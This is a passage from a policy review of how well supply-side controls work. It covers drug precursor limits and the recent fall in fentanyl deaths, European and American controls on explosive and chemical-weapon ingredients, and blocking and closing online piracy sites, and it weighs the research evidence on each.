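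The fall in hospital admissions was a benefit even though it was temporary. If admissions fell by half and then climbed back in a straight line over 18 months, the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. The total harm from a drug depends on how much of it people use, so even a temporary fall spares the people who would have gone to hospital during it.

### Doubts about the early successes

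In 2003, James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu reported sharp falls in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions after the American chemical controls of 1989, 1995 and 1997. In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins checked whether other records showed the same falls.

They found a rival explanation for the 1989 decline. National emergency department records that mentioned methamphetamine fell by 40%, but those that mentioned other drugs also fell, by 25%. That August, a Colombian trafficking group assassinated Colombia's leading presidential candidate, and the Colombian and American governments responded by cracking down on cocaine. Nobody had fully explained why heroin and marijuana cases fell too. Whatever caused the wider fall may have accounted for some or even most of the fall in methamphetamine cases.

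Other records supported the 1995 result more strongly than the 1997 result. In 1995, emergency department mentions of methamphetamine fell by 31% while mentions of other drugs rose slightly. Among male arrestees in San Diego, the share who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. However, the price data that Reuter and Caulkins used showed no increase in 1995. That is hard to reconcile with the tripling that Dobkin and Nicosia later reported, unless the spike was too short or too local to appear in the data. For 1997, arrestees' positive tests fell in only one of the five cities with the most methamphetamine use, and national treatment admissions did not fall.

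Reuter and Caulkins also objected to judging a rule by the size of its initial effect. Cunningham and Liu had found that the effects almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. A rule's benefit depends on the total harm it prevents over that time, which must be weighed against the burden on companies and the loss of useful medicines. If the burden continues after illegal drug makers have adapted, a rule that was worthwhile in its first year can become a net loss. Reuter and Caulkins called for at least a crude estimate of costs and benefits.

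Cunningham's team published twelve studies, which supply many of the positive findings on precursor controls. Giommoni considers them among the most substantial work in the field, but notes that the team sometimes made assumptions too readily about when a rule should start to work, that similar rules had uneven effects, and that the studies neglected other explanations for sudden changes. The findings on the 1995 episode are more credible than most of the others because Dobkin and Nicosia analyzed it separately.

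### Limits on cold medicines

By the early 2000s, many small American laboratories were getting their precursors from cold medicines on pharmacy shelves. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. Federal purchase limits followed in April 2006, and federal rules on storage, identification and logbooks followed that September.

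The states acted at different times, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could use difference-in-differences in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* (2014). Using monthly data and allowing for each state's existing trend, they found that the limits reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. In the working paper, they estimate that American output fell by less, about 25%, because the smallest laboratories declined most.

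The researchers found no sign that people used less methamphetamine. Its price, adjusted for quality, did not rise. Positive results in workplace and hospital drug tests did not change significantly, and neither did arrests for possession. Each measure has gaps; the workplace data, for example, ended in April 2006, too early to follow the last states for a full year. A small fall in use could have escaped notice, but a large one would probably have shown up in at least one of these records.

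The limits affected only small laboratories, which bought medicines at pharmacies. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, did not need American pharmacies, and they could sell to the small laboratories' customers when those laboratories closed. Dobkin and colleagues found evidence that some American producers bought precursors in neighbouring states that had no limits, but no evidence that they systematically moved their laboratories there. The researchers concluded that production had moved abroad.

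Two economists, Freylejer and Orr, later estimated the size of this shift, and Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray report their results. Precursor controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imports then rose from around 60% of the market to 75–85% in the areas closest to the Mexican border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest away. The extra imports removed 62% to 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring leakage in a drug market, although it measures prices instead of harm.

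Small producers could also get round a purchase limit by smurfing, or splitting a large purchase among many buyers who each stay under the limit. States introduced logbooks to catch people who made repeated purchases, but a paper logbook in one shop does not show the same person's purchases in another. Queensland, Australia, had pharmacies record sales in a linked electronic system. Laboratory detections rose once 90% of pharmacies had joined, and researchers suggested that producers had changed their methods and that more of the drug was coming from elsewhere.

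Mississippi made smurfing much harder in 2010 by requiring a prescription. Seizures of laboratories there had already fallen by 63% after the state's 2005 limits, and they then fell by a further 50% to 77%, depending on the study. The price of methamphetamine did not change, so the rule had no visible effect on how easily people could buy the drug, even though it nearly eliminated small laboratories.

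Having fewer laboratories is still a benefit, because they are dangerous and leave toxic waste. Closing one makes its neighbours safer even if all its customers find another dealer. The American limits therefore had low leakage for harm from domestic laboratories, but leakage close to 1 for harm from domestic drug use. They may also have caused harm. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray cite a study that found that the state limits raised burglary by about 3% and theft by nearly 4%. The limits also meant that people with colds had to ask for medicine at the counter.

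### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a small error in the dose can kill. During Donald Trump's first term, China restricted fentanyl-related substances. Mexican criminal groups responded by making the drug themselves with precursor chemicals from Chinese companies. This early rule mostly moved production to another country, and American deaths continued to rise.

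Drug overdoses killed 112,418 people in the United States in the 12 months to August 2023, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). In the 12 months to April 2026 they killed an estimated 66,937, or 40% fewer. Much of the fall was in deaths from fentanyl. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (CDC, 2026) reports that the death rate from synthetic opioids other than methadone, which are mostly fentanyl, fell 35.6% in one year.

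In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov, Reuter, Caulkins and three colleagues proposed in the journal Science that a shortage of fentanyl had caused much of the decline, and that Chinese controls on precursors had probably caused the shortage. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) summarises their evidence, which came from several sources. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that American authorities seized fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. The number of seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, although the police had strong political reasons to keep looking.

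Users also complained of shortages online. Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, searched a fentanyl forum on Reddit for the word "drought". It appeared in about 1 in 760 discussions (18 of 13,682) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in about 1 in 28 (143 of 3,993) between July 2023 and October 2024. There were so many posts about shortages that moderators temporarily banned them, so the true increase may have been larger.

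The researchers compared the US with Canada to look for the source of the shortage. American dealers mostly import finished fentanyl from Mexico, whereas Canadian groups mostly import precursors and make the drug in Canada. Little fentanyl crosses the border between the two countries. A conflict between Mexican cartels or better policing of the Mexican border should therefore have left Canada largely unaffected, but Canadian deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Both supply chains use Chinese precursors. Hille (2026), in *Collapse in fentanyl supply led US overdose deaths to plummet*, quotes a 2025 report in which the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) said that many fentanyl makers in Mexico were struggling to get precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled ones abroad.

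### What the Chinese controls may have contributed

The best-known Chinese measures came too late to have started the decline. In November 2023, several months after American deaths began to fall, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to act together against Chinese suppliers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* reports that China then arrested about 300 people and restricted about 55 more synthetic substances. The Chinese embassy says the government closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025.

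Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the Science paper, suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, doubts this, because relations between the two countries were poor in mid-2023 and China would have wanted to publicise any help it gave. An employee of a Chinese chemical company told the newspaper that the firm no longer sold much abroad, but that doing so was "not much trouble".

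The most detailed criticism comes from Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, the two should rise together as well as fall together. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the purity of seized powder doubled, from 12.8% to 25.8%. Over the same months, the rate of fentanyl deaths fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, but rose by 9% in the West. Purity then fell by more than half in a year, and deaths fell by 44% to 49% in all four regions.

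Overdose deaths and drug purity could fall at the same time without one causing the other. To test for this, Dasgupta and colleagues compared deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which can directly change how a drug affects the body. Both had a stronger simple correlation with deaths than purity did in the Science paper. The purity figures are also unreliable as a national average. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA focused on testing large seizures, which are usually purer than what users buy, and 44% of the powder samples in 2023 came from the South.

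This criticism shows that the purity series is not enough evidence on its own, but it does not rule out a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues had only 15 months of rising purity and 12 of falling purity to analyse, which made a real effect hard to detect. They accept that local changes in supply may have saved lives. By Dasgupta's count, overdose deaths had peaked in 45 states before mid-2023, so something other than a shortage must have started the decline in most of the country. But in every region, deaths fell fastest in 2024, when a shortage could have added to the decline.

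Urine tests provide evidence about the drug supply that doesn't depend on police seizures. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) analysed tests of people in treatment for addiction. From early 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South. Weaker drugs could explain the fall, but so could users taking less.

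In the West, concentrations fell by 59% up to the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268%, which left them about 50% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than at the start of 2023. Over roughly the same period, western users shifted from counterfeit pills to powder, which is generally stronger, and deaths in several western states began to rise in late 2024. These increases would be unexpected if Chinese controls were still restricting supply to the whole country. Producers may have found other precursors and sent more fentanyl west, or the West may simply have changed to powder later than other regions.

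The national decline in overdose deaths has continued but slowed. Deaths fell by 24% from 2023 to 2024, and CDC (2026) estimates that they fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, to 67,798. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) found that deaths had risen in 430 counties and fallen in 842. Nearly half of counties had too few deaths for the CDC to publish exact numbers.

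Researchers disagree most about how much of the fall in deaths was due to reduced supply. Other possible causes include wider distribution of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, better access to treatment, fewer people starting to use opioids, and more cautious use by those who continue. Reuter argues that naloxone can't explain the fall and that lower demand would have reduced prices, which did not happen. Yet deaths involving cocaine and methamphetamine also fell, and a shortage of fentanyl precursors would not obviously explain a fall in those that did not involve fentanyl.

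*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few numerical estimates of how much supply contributed to the fall in opioid deaths. Fentanyl's share of drug seizures fell from 28.8% to 23.2% while opioid deaths halved. Comparing states over time, the researchers linked the smaller share to about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the decline. Their measure counts weak and strong fentanyl seizures equally, so it misses the dilution central to the shortage theory. Supply could account for well over 9.2% of the decline, but nobody has a reliable figure, and part of any supply effect may be unrelated to China.

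Chinese controls would be valuable even if they contributed only a little to the fall in overdose deaths. Annual deaths are about 45,000 below their peak. If the controls account for a tenth of that fall, they prevent about 4,500 deaths a year, even though a company in Hubei can still sell the chemicals to anyone determined to buy them.

### Which controls worked

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray searched for every quantitative evaluation of a precursor control that met basic design standards. They found 26 studies of 37 interventions, 14 of which they judged effective. Twenty of the studies came from the United States, 23 covered methamphetamine, and none covered fentanyl.

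| What the intervention targeted | Interventions | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| A company diverting precursors | 2 | 2 |

These counts give only a rough idea of how often controls work. The reviewers count the 1995 company closure and the ephedrine restrictions of the same year as separate successes, although both probably get credit for much of the same fall in drug use. Some of the retail successes reduced the number of laboratories without making the drug scarcer. Still, the difference between wholesale and retail controls is to be expected, since large producers don't buy at pharmacies.

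The successful interventions removed an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. In 2007 Mexico acted against a pharmaceutical company it suspected of illegally importing pseudoephedrine. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and past-month use across the United States fell by 45%. American limits on retail sales in the same decade had no such effect, so controlling a large supplier in Mexico reduced American use more than regulating thousands of American shops did.

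Some of the rules that failed covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using. A 2005 American rule on certain chemical mixtures had no effect on heroin, because heroin producers typically used the pure chemical, which the 1989 law already covered. The reviewers point out that such a rule may still be useful if it blocks a substitute before anyone needs it. An evaluation based on sudden changes in the market would miss that benefit.

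Other controls failed because another supplier was close by. When the Czech Republic restricted medicines containing methamphetamine precursors in 2009, arrests and poisonings did not fall. Organised groups took over more of the trade and bought precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules. In Canada, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions rose by about a fifth after each of two rounds of controls in 2003 and 2004. These increases do not suggest that the controls helped, though they do not prove that the controls made matters worse.

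How long a control lasts also depends on the drug. Disruptions to methamphetamine supply typically lasted four months to two years. After the 1989 law, heroin was scarcer for two to five years. After a 2006 American rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, the drug's price doubled and the number of Americans who had used it in the past year fell 32%, with little sign of recovery after seven years. Methamphetamine makers can easily change ingredients and move their laboratories, while heroin and cocaine producers have fewer substitutes and can't relocate as easily.

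The cocaine result is so large that the reviewers want more evidence before relying on it. Every country that uses cocaine imports it from South America, so if the American rule disrupted production, prices and use should have changed in other countries too. Researchers have not yet checked whether they did. They also don't know how much of any effect comes from the rule itself and how much from vigorous enforcement, because none of the 26 studies examined enforcement in depth.

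The most recent intervention in the review dates from 2010. Since then, chemists have created precursors with no legitimate use to get around the lists of controlled substances. A control on a medicine ingredient binds pharmaceutical companies, which have a reputation and a legal business to protect. A company set up to supply illegal drug makers with an unlisted chemical has much less to lose.

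## Controls on the chemicals used in bombs and chemical weapons

A drug laboratory has to keep buying precursors, but a bomber may need to buy only once. The harm from a large bombing or a nerve agent attack comes from a single event, so refusing nine buyers may achieve little if the tenth gets the chemicals and kills dozens of people.

### How Europe restricts bomb ingredients

Attackers often make their own explosives because finished ones are hard to buy. A company in the European Union that wants explosives for mining or demolition generally needs official approval before each delivery (Hübelbauer, 2026, *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*). The ingredients are harder to control because they have many ordinary uses. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) lists disinfectants, pesticides, shampoos and nail polish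 removers among the products that contain them at low concentrations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 98/2013*, which applied from September 2014, divided chemicals used to make bombs into two lists. Each country could ban sales to the public of chemicals on the first list above a set concentration, require buyers to have a licence, or require sellers to register each sale. The public could buy chemicals on the second list without a licence or registration. Sellers had to report suspicious purchases, thefts and unexplained losses of chemicals on either list to a national contact point, and they could refuse a sale.

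The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced these rules in February 2021. It stopped countries from using registration instead of a ban or licensing, and gave sellers 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase. It also restricted two more chemicals and, according to EUbusiness, required countries to check an applicant's criminal record before issuing a licence. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 EU countries with a ban and eight that license at least one chemical, but does not specify the system in the other three.

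Businesses can still buy restricted chemicals if they need them for their work. Hübelbauer argues that sellers check these customers less strictly than the authorities check a private person who applies for a licence, so someone posing as a professional may buy them more easily than an honest hobbyist.

### The lapsed American programme

The United States focused on sites that store dangerous chemicals. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk sites to meet 18 security standards and let federal inspectors visit. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. It had not been restored by September 2026, according to *Chemical Security*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

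CFATS covered about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. It checked about 500,000 people with access to the covered facilities against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches. A match doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. Companies cannot run the check themselves because they don't have access to the watchlist. GAO recommended that the government offer voluntary checks, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed, partly because the legal framework for them no longer exists.

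The lapse could have shown what the programme was worth, but by June 2026 officials had not assessed its effect and no longer kept the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. The chemical security staff also shrank from 214 to 52 in a year, so the government has fewer people to notice if security gets worse.

CFATS did little about sales in shops or online. In 2007 Congress ordered a separate system for sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, but officials never put it into effect. A 2026 budget proposal quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026) gives that delay and the end of CFATS as reasons for cutting $40 million from the programme.

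### Export controls on chemical weapons precursors

The Australia Group coordinates national export controls on the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission formed it in 1985, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, as the group's secretariat explains in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. It now has 43 participants, including the EU.

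The group's participants agree on lists of items to control, but each government decides on export licences under its own law, and the group has no power to block a shipment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that participation is voluntary, although participants are expected to refuse an export when they suspect a weapons programme. They also tell each other about refusals and consult before approving a sale that another participant has turned down, so a buyer whom Germany has refused can't simply place the same order in Japan. China and Russia do not belong to the group but have their own controls.

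### What the evaluations found

The European Commission reported that, in January 2017, 23 countries fully complied with the first European rules, which dated from 2013. This formal compliance did not stop terrorists from obtaining the ingredients, and between 2015 and 2019, while the rules applied, attackers used homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon. In its 2018 assessment, the Commission blamed weak enforcement, poor awareness among sellers and differences between countries, among other problems. EU lawmakers still wrote in the 2019 regulation that the old rules had helped reduce the threat.

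Neither claim comes with an estimate of how many attacks there would have been without the rules. A new evaluation was due by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission was still working on it in September. In its public consultation for the evaluation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the Commission asked how serious a threat alternative ingredients not covered by the rules pose. If attackers can easily switch to them, leakage will be high.

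The best-known independent study, the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), concluded that the US government needed to pay more attention to retail sales of chemicals used in bombs, especially online. The National Academies compared a ban on sales to the public, licences, a register of buyers and stronger voluntary measures. They had too little evidence to calculate the benefits of each, so their comparison was qualitative, and they asked the government for a more rigorous one before it chose.

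### Three buyers the controls did not stop

In July 2011 Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and shot dead 69 more at a youth camp on Utøya. He had set up a farm business, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy the chemicals for the bomb. The EU's precursor rules did not take effect in Norway until December 2014, but a ban on sales to the public would not have covered him anyway, because farmers count as professional users. In 2017 the Commission proposed extending the rules to professionals, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The 2019 regulation makes sellers ask business customers for proof of who they are and what they do, which would have made his cover story harder to maintain, but perhaps not impossible.

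Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, bought chemicals through companies it controlled. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than 20 people and injuring thousands. The sect had money, trained chemists and its own factory, so refusing sales to private individuals would hardly have affected it. But the purchases left records, and after the Matsumoto attack police traced some of them to companies linked to the sect. Police were preparing to raid the sect's buildings when it attacked the subway, and the raids began two days later.

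Syria had the resources of a state. In 2014 the British government said that chemicals British companies exported to Syria in the 1980s had probably been used in its nerve agent programme. Export controls were much looser then, and tightening them later could not undo what Syria had already bought or learned. Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. Syria then joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and gave up its declared stocks, but its forces used sarin again in 2017, killing more than 80 people. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three European companies of exporting chemicals to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the required licences.

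### Why so few attacks make the effect hard to measure

The total number of terrorist attacks in the EU does not show whether the stricter precursor rules that took effect in 2021 worked, because most of the attacks did not involve explosives. The total rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023 and then fell to 58 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), so the rules' apparent effect also depends on which year is compared with 2019. Hübelbauer reports only 11 bombings in 2024, ten of them with improvised devices.

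Suppose a rule reduces the average number of bombings from ten a year to eight. If bombings happen independently, chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about three, more than the rule's effect. A researcher would need roughly 35 years of data from before the rule and 35 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a fall from ten to five would take about five years of data on each side. Small effects are therefore almost impossible to detect, even though preventing two bombings a year would be a considerable achievement.

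The most harmful attacks are also the rarest, so there is little data on whether controls prevent them. The National Academies note that the United States had no attack with a very large homemade bomb between the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and their study, a period of about 23 years. If such attacks happened once every 20 years on average, there would be a 32% chance of none in 23 years. If a rule halved their frequency, the chance would rise only to 56%, so 23 years without an attack would be weak evidence that the rule worked. The federal government had no strict retail controls during those years, but if it had introduced them in 1996, many people would probably have credited them for the lack of attacks.

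Comparing countries does not solve the problem, because the EU's members adopted their rules at about the same time and chemicals move easily between them. Governments also tend to tighten controls after unusually bad years, and the number of attacks would probably have fallen after those years anyway.

An alternative is to calculate how much harm a rule must prevent to justify its cost. The watchlist checks under CFATS cost the government about $500,000 a year. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the checks would be worthwhile if they saved one life every 20 years. This calculation leaves out the cost to companies and the intrusion on 500,000 workers, and it doesn't establish whether the checks saved anyone. But it shows that the checks could be justified by an effect too small to detect in the number of attacks.

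### Stopping beginners and slowing experts

Precursor rules probably stop inexperienced people most often. In 2024, almost a third of terrorism suspects in the EU were under 20, according to the European Commission, and lone attackers carried out 20 of the 24 jihadist attacks. A teenager acting alone will find it harder to pass for a chemical company than Aum Shinrikyo did. However, many of the people a shop turns away would have failed to build a working bomb, so the number of refused customers overstates the number of prevented attacks. In Austria in 2023, for example, two pipe bombs placed under cars only partly exploded and injured nobody.

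Some attackers who give up on explosives will use another weapon. Knives and vehicles are usually less deadly than a large bomb, but in Nice in 2016 a man killed 86 people with a lorry, almost four times as many as the Manchester bomber killed the following year. Breivik told the court that he had planned several bombs, found the work much harder than expected, and settled for one bomb and a shooting. The shooting caused most of the deaths. He struggled mainly with making the bomb rather than buying the ingredients, but a precursor rule that made bombs harder to build could lead other attackers to switch weapons too.

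Controls can also leave a capable attacker with a weaker weapon. After Syria gave up its declared stocks in 2013, most of its known chemical attacks used chlorine, which is far less lethal than sarin. Chlorine has so many civilian uses, including water treatment, that no export rule could realistically keep it out of the country. Disarmament was the main reason for the switch to chlorine, since export controls alone had not prevented Syria from building up its stocks. Controls may have made the stocks slower and more expensive to replace, but the 2017 sarin attack shows that Syria still had some sarin or could make more.

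### Reports from sellers

Businesses can alert the police to suspicious purchases that the rules do not prevent. In 2011 an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas, Khalid Aldawsari, and a freight company separately alerted the local police. The FBI found that he had been researching targets, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. In Germany in 2015, staff at a hardware store reported a couple's purchase, and police found a pipe bomb in the couple's home. A court convicted the man of explosives and weapons offences but could not establish that he had been planning an attack, so it is unclear how much harm the report prevented.

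A few successes don't show how often reporting works, because nobody knows how many plotters bought chemicals without arousing suspicion. The police must also find the important reports among many harmless ones. A ban on sales to the public can make this easier, even if it doesn't directly stop any bombers, by reducing the number of harmless reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shops make ten million sales of a chemical each year, ten of them to bombers, and that staff report six of those ten sales and one in every 10,000 of the rest. The police receive about 1,006 reports, of which six matter. If a ban removes nine-tenths of the innocent purchases and the bombers keep buying, the police receive about 106 reports, including the same six.

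The police also have to act on the information they receive. In December 2010, more than seven months before Breivik's attack, Norwegian customs officers gave the country's security service a list of people who had bought from a chemical supplier in Poland. Breivik's name was on it, but the service did not look into him before the attack. An independent commission later concluded that the service could have become aware of him beforehand if it had worked better, but found no basis for saying it could and should have prevented the attack.

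## Enforcement against online piracy

Online piracy is the unauthorised copying and sharing of films, music and other copyrighted work. A shop that refuses to sell fertiliser to a bomber keeps control of the fertiliser, but a film studio loses control of a film once somebody puts it on the internet, because anyone can make perfect copies at almost no cost. Online piracy is therefore a test of whether a rule can still reduce harm when nobody can recall the goods.

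The harm from piracy depends on its total volume, but less piracy doesn't always help rights holders, the owners of the work. Someone who can't reach a pirate site can find another one, pay for a legal service, or watch nothing. Rights holders earn money only from the people who pay, so the most useful studies measure legal use as well as piracy.

### Tools against users, sites and intermediaries

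Rights holders and governments can warn, sue or fine users, or act against piracy sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes cyberlockers, which store pirated files, from link sites, which only list links to files stored elsewhere. Police can take files offline by seizing a cyberlocker's servers, but if they seize a link site's servers, the files remain and someone else can make a new list.

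Many pirate sites are abroad, so courts often order domestic internet providers to block them. Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) describe the usual methods in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*. A provider can refuse to look up a site's domain name, the address people type, or to carry traffic to its IP address, the number that identifies a server. Users can get round a domain block in seconds by changing one setting. They can also use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country, and the site can move to a new address.

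Search engines, advertising networks and payment companies can make pirate sites harder to find and less profitable. In one study that Danaher and colleagues summarise, a private company made websites remove pirated e-books and had search engines delist them, and sales of those titles rose by 15%. None of the nine evaluations in their summary tested pressure on advertising or payment companies.

### Threatening users

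In April 2009 a new Swedish law suddenly made illegal file sharing riskier. It let rights holders request the personal details of people they suspected, according to TorrentFreak (2014), a news site that covers piracy. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland in a difference-in-differences study. They found that the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in the first six months.

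The effects then faded, which Danaher and colleagues link to lax enforcement. Six months of sales at 36% above normal still amount to about two extra months' worth, so record companies gained something from a law that people soon stopped fearing. An earlier version of the study, Adermon and Liang's *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs, so film companies apparently did not benefit.

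In 2009 France passed HADOPI, a law under which users received warnings before any penalty. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* compares the four major record companies' iTunes sales in France with their sales in other European countries. French sales rose by about 25% as people became aware of the law. But a later evaluation of similar laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue, perhaps because going to the cinema is a poor substitute for downloading a film for free at home. Governments have since become less willing to act against users, because it is expensive and unpopular.

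### Closing a single site

The American government closed Megaupload, a cyberlocker with more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, in January 2012. Researchers measured the effect by comparing 12 countries where different shares of internet users had visited the site the month before (World IP Review, *Study reports higher online film sales since Megaupload demise*, 2013). *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2013) found that the closure raised three large film studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5% to 8.5%. The gain showed no sign of disappearing during the 18 weeks of data. Smaller companies may have lost revenue, since another study found that cinema revenue rose for large films but fell for independent ones.

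The closure of kino.to, a popular German link site, in 2011 had much less effect. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) followed the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three comparison countries, and found that kino.to's users quickly switched to other pirate sites. An earlier analysis, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, found that the site's users cut their piracy by 30% in the first four weeks but increased their use of licensed film sites by only 2.5%. It also found that new pirate sites appeared rapidly and left the market divided among more sites. The next closure would therefore have removed a smaller share of the market.

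These two cases suggest that a closure works if it removes the files and fails if it removes only a list of links, but a third case is harder to classify. In November 2015 Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, a link site with about 60 million visits a month. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) studied 2,557 Brazilian internet users and found that people who had used the site increased their visits to similar pirate sites by 20%, but also visited Netflix 6% more often and spent 11% more time there. Students and unemployed people were less likely to turn to Netflix, probably because of the price. MegafilmesHD had a simple Portuguese interface and mostly listed films that Brazilians could follow, so it may have been harder to replace than kino.to.

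### Britain blocks one site, then many

The best comparison between blocking one site and blocking many comes from Britain, where courts ordered three rounds of blocks on piracy sites between 2012 and 2014. Each round applied to six internet providers that together had 98% of the market. The comparison is also relevant to "nudify" sites, which use AI to make fake nude images.

Almost everyone in the country lost access to the sites at once, so Danaher and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared people by how often they had visited the sites before the block. A block makes little difference to someone who never used the sites, so if heavy users change their behaviour much more than light users do, the block is probably the reason. For 2014, the researchers had individual browsing records from 24,620 people. For 2012 and 2013, the company that collected the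 records released only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less certain.

| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | The Pirate Bay | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Fell 80–95% | Fell 80–90% | Fell 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Rose for torrent sites | Fell for cyberlockers, unclear for torrent sites | Fell |
| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
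| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Rose 8% | Rose 7–12% |

The Pirate Bay was Britain's most popular pirate site in 2012, with a reported 3.7 million users. It was a torrent site, which helps users download files from each other. Its heaviest users' average monthly visits fell from 231 to 12 after the site was blocked, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103.

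Those figures may overstate the block's success. This group's visits to pirate sites fell by far more than they rose, but one visit can produce several downloads, and people selected for unusually heavy use of a site would probably have used it somewhat less afterwards anyway. The group did not visit paid streaming sites more often, and the block brought the film studios no lasting benefit.

The later blocks increased legal use only a little. The 7% to 12% rise in 2014 amounts to two or three extra viewing sessions a year for each affected person. Danaher and colleagues estimate that about 4 million households had used the blocked sites and had no paid subscription. Between 44,000 and 60,000 of them (1.1% to 1.5%) subscribed because of the blocks. At the Netflix prices of the time, £6.99 to £9.99 a month, these new subscribers would have paid £3.7 million to £7.2 million if they had all stayed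 for a year. This excludes existing customers who might otherwise have cancelled. The researchers had no figures for what the blocks cost.

The estimated fall in other piracy in 2014 is less reliable than the rise in legal use. Heavy users' visits to unblocked pirate sites were already declining slightly before the blocks, so the researchers make no claim about how much of the later fall the blocks caused.

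### Why many blocks did more than one

Someone who loses access to one pirate site probably knows another. If dozens are blocked at once, that person has to find a replacement, learn to use it, and risk downloading malware. For a casual user, paying for Netflix may be less trouble. An experienced pirate may find a new site in minutes, but blocking can still be worthwhile if enough casual users switch to paid services.

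Danaher and colleagues also considered whether large rounds of blocks frightened users by making enforcement look stricter. Fear should have reduced every kind of piracy, but they found that visits to unblocked cyberlockers fell in 2013 while visits to unblocked torrent sites did not. Some of the blocked sites had listed links to files on cyberlockers, so blocking them made those files harder to find. Torrent sites did not depend on these lists. The extra effort of finding files therefore explains the pattern better than fear does.

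Britain blocked more sites at once in 2014 than in 2012, but paid streaming had also become much more common by then. Netflix had launched there only four months before the Pirate Bay block. It was not yet available in Germany when kino.to closed, but it was in Brazil when police closed MegafilmesHD. Some of the apparent benefit of blocking many sites together may therefore have come from the arrival of a convenient legal substitute. Comparing heavy and light users accounts for Netflix's general growth, but it can't show whether the 2014 blocks would have worked without Netflix.

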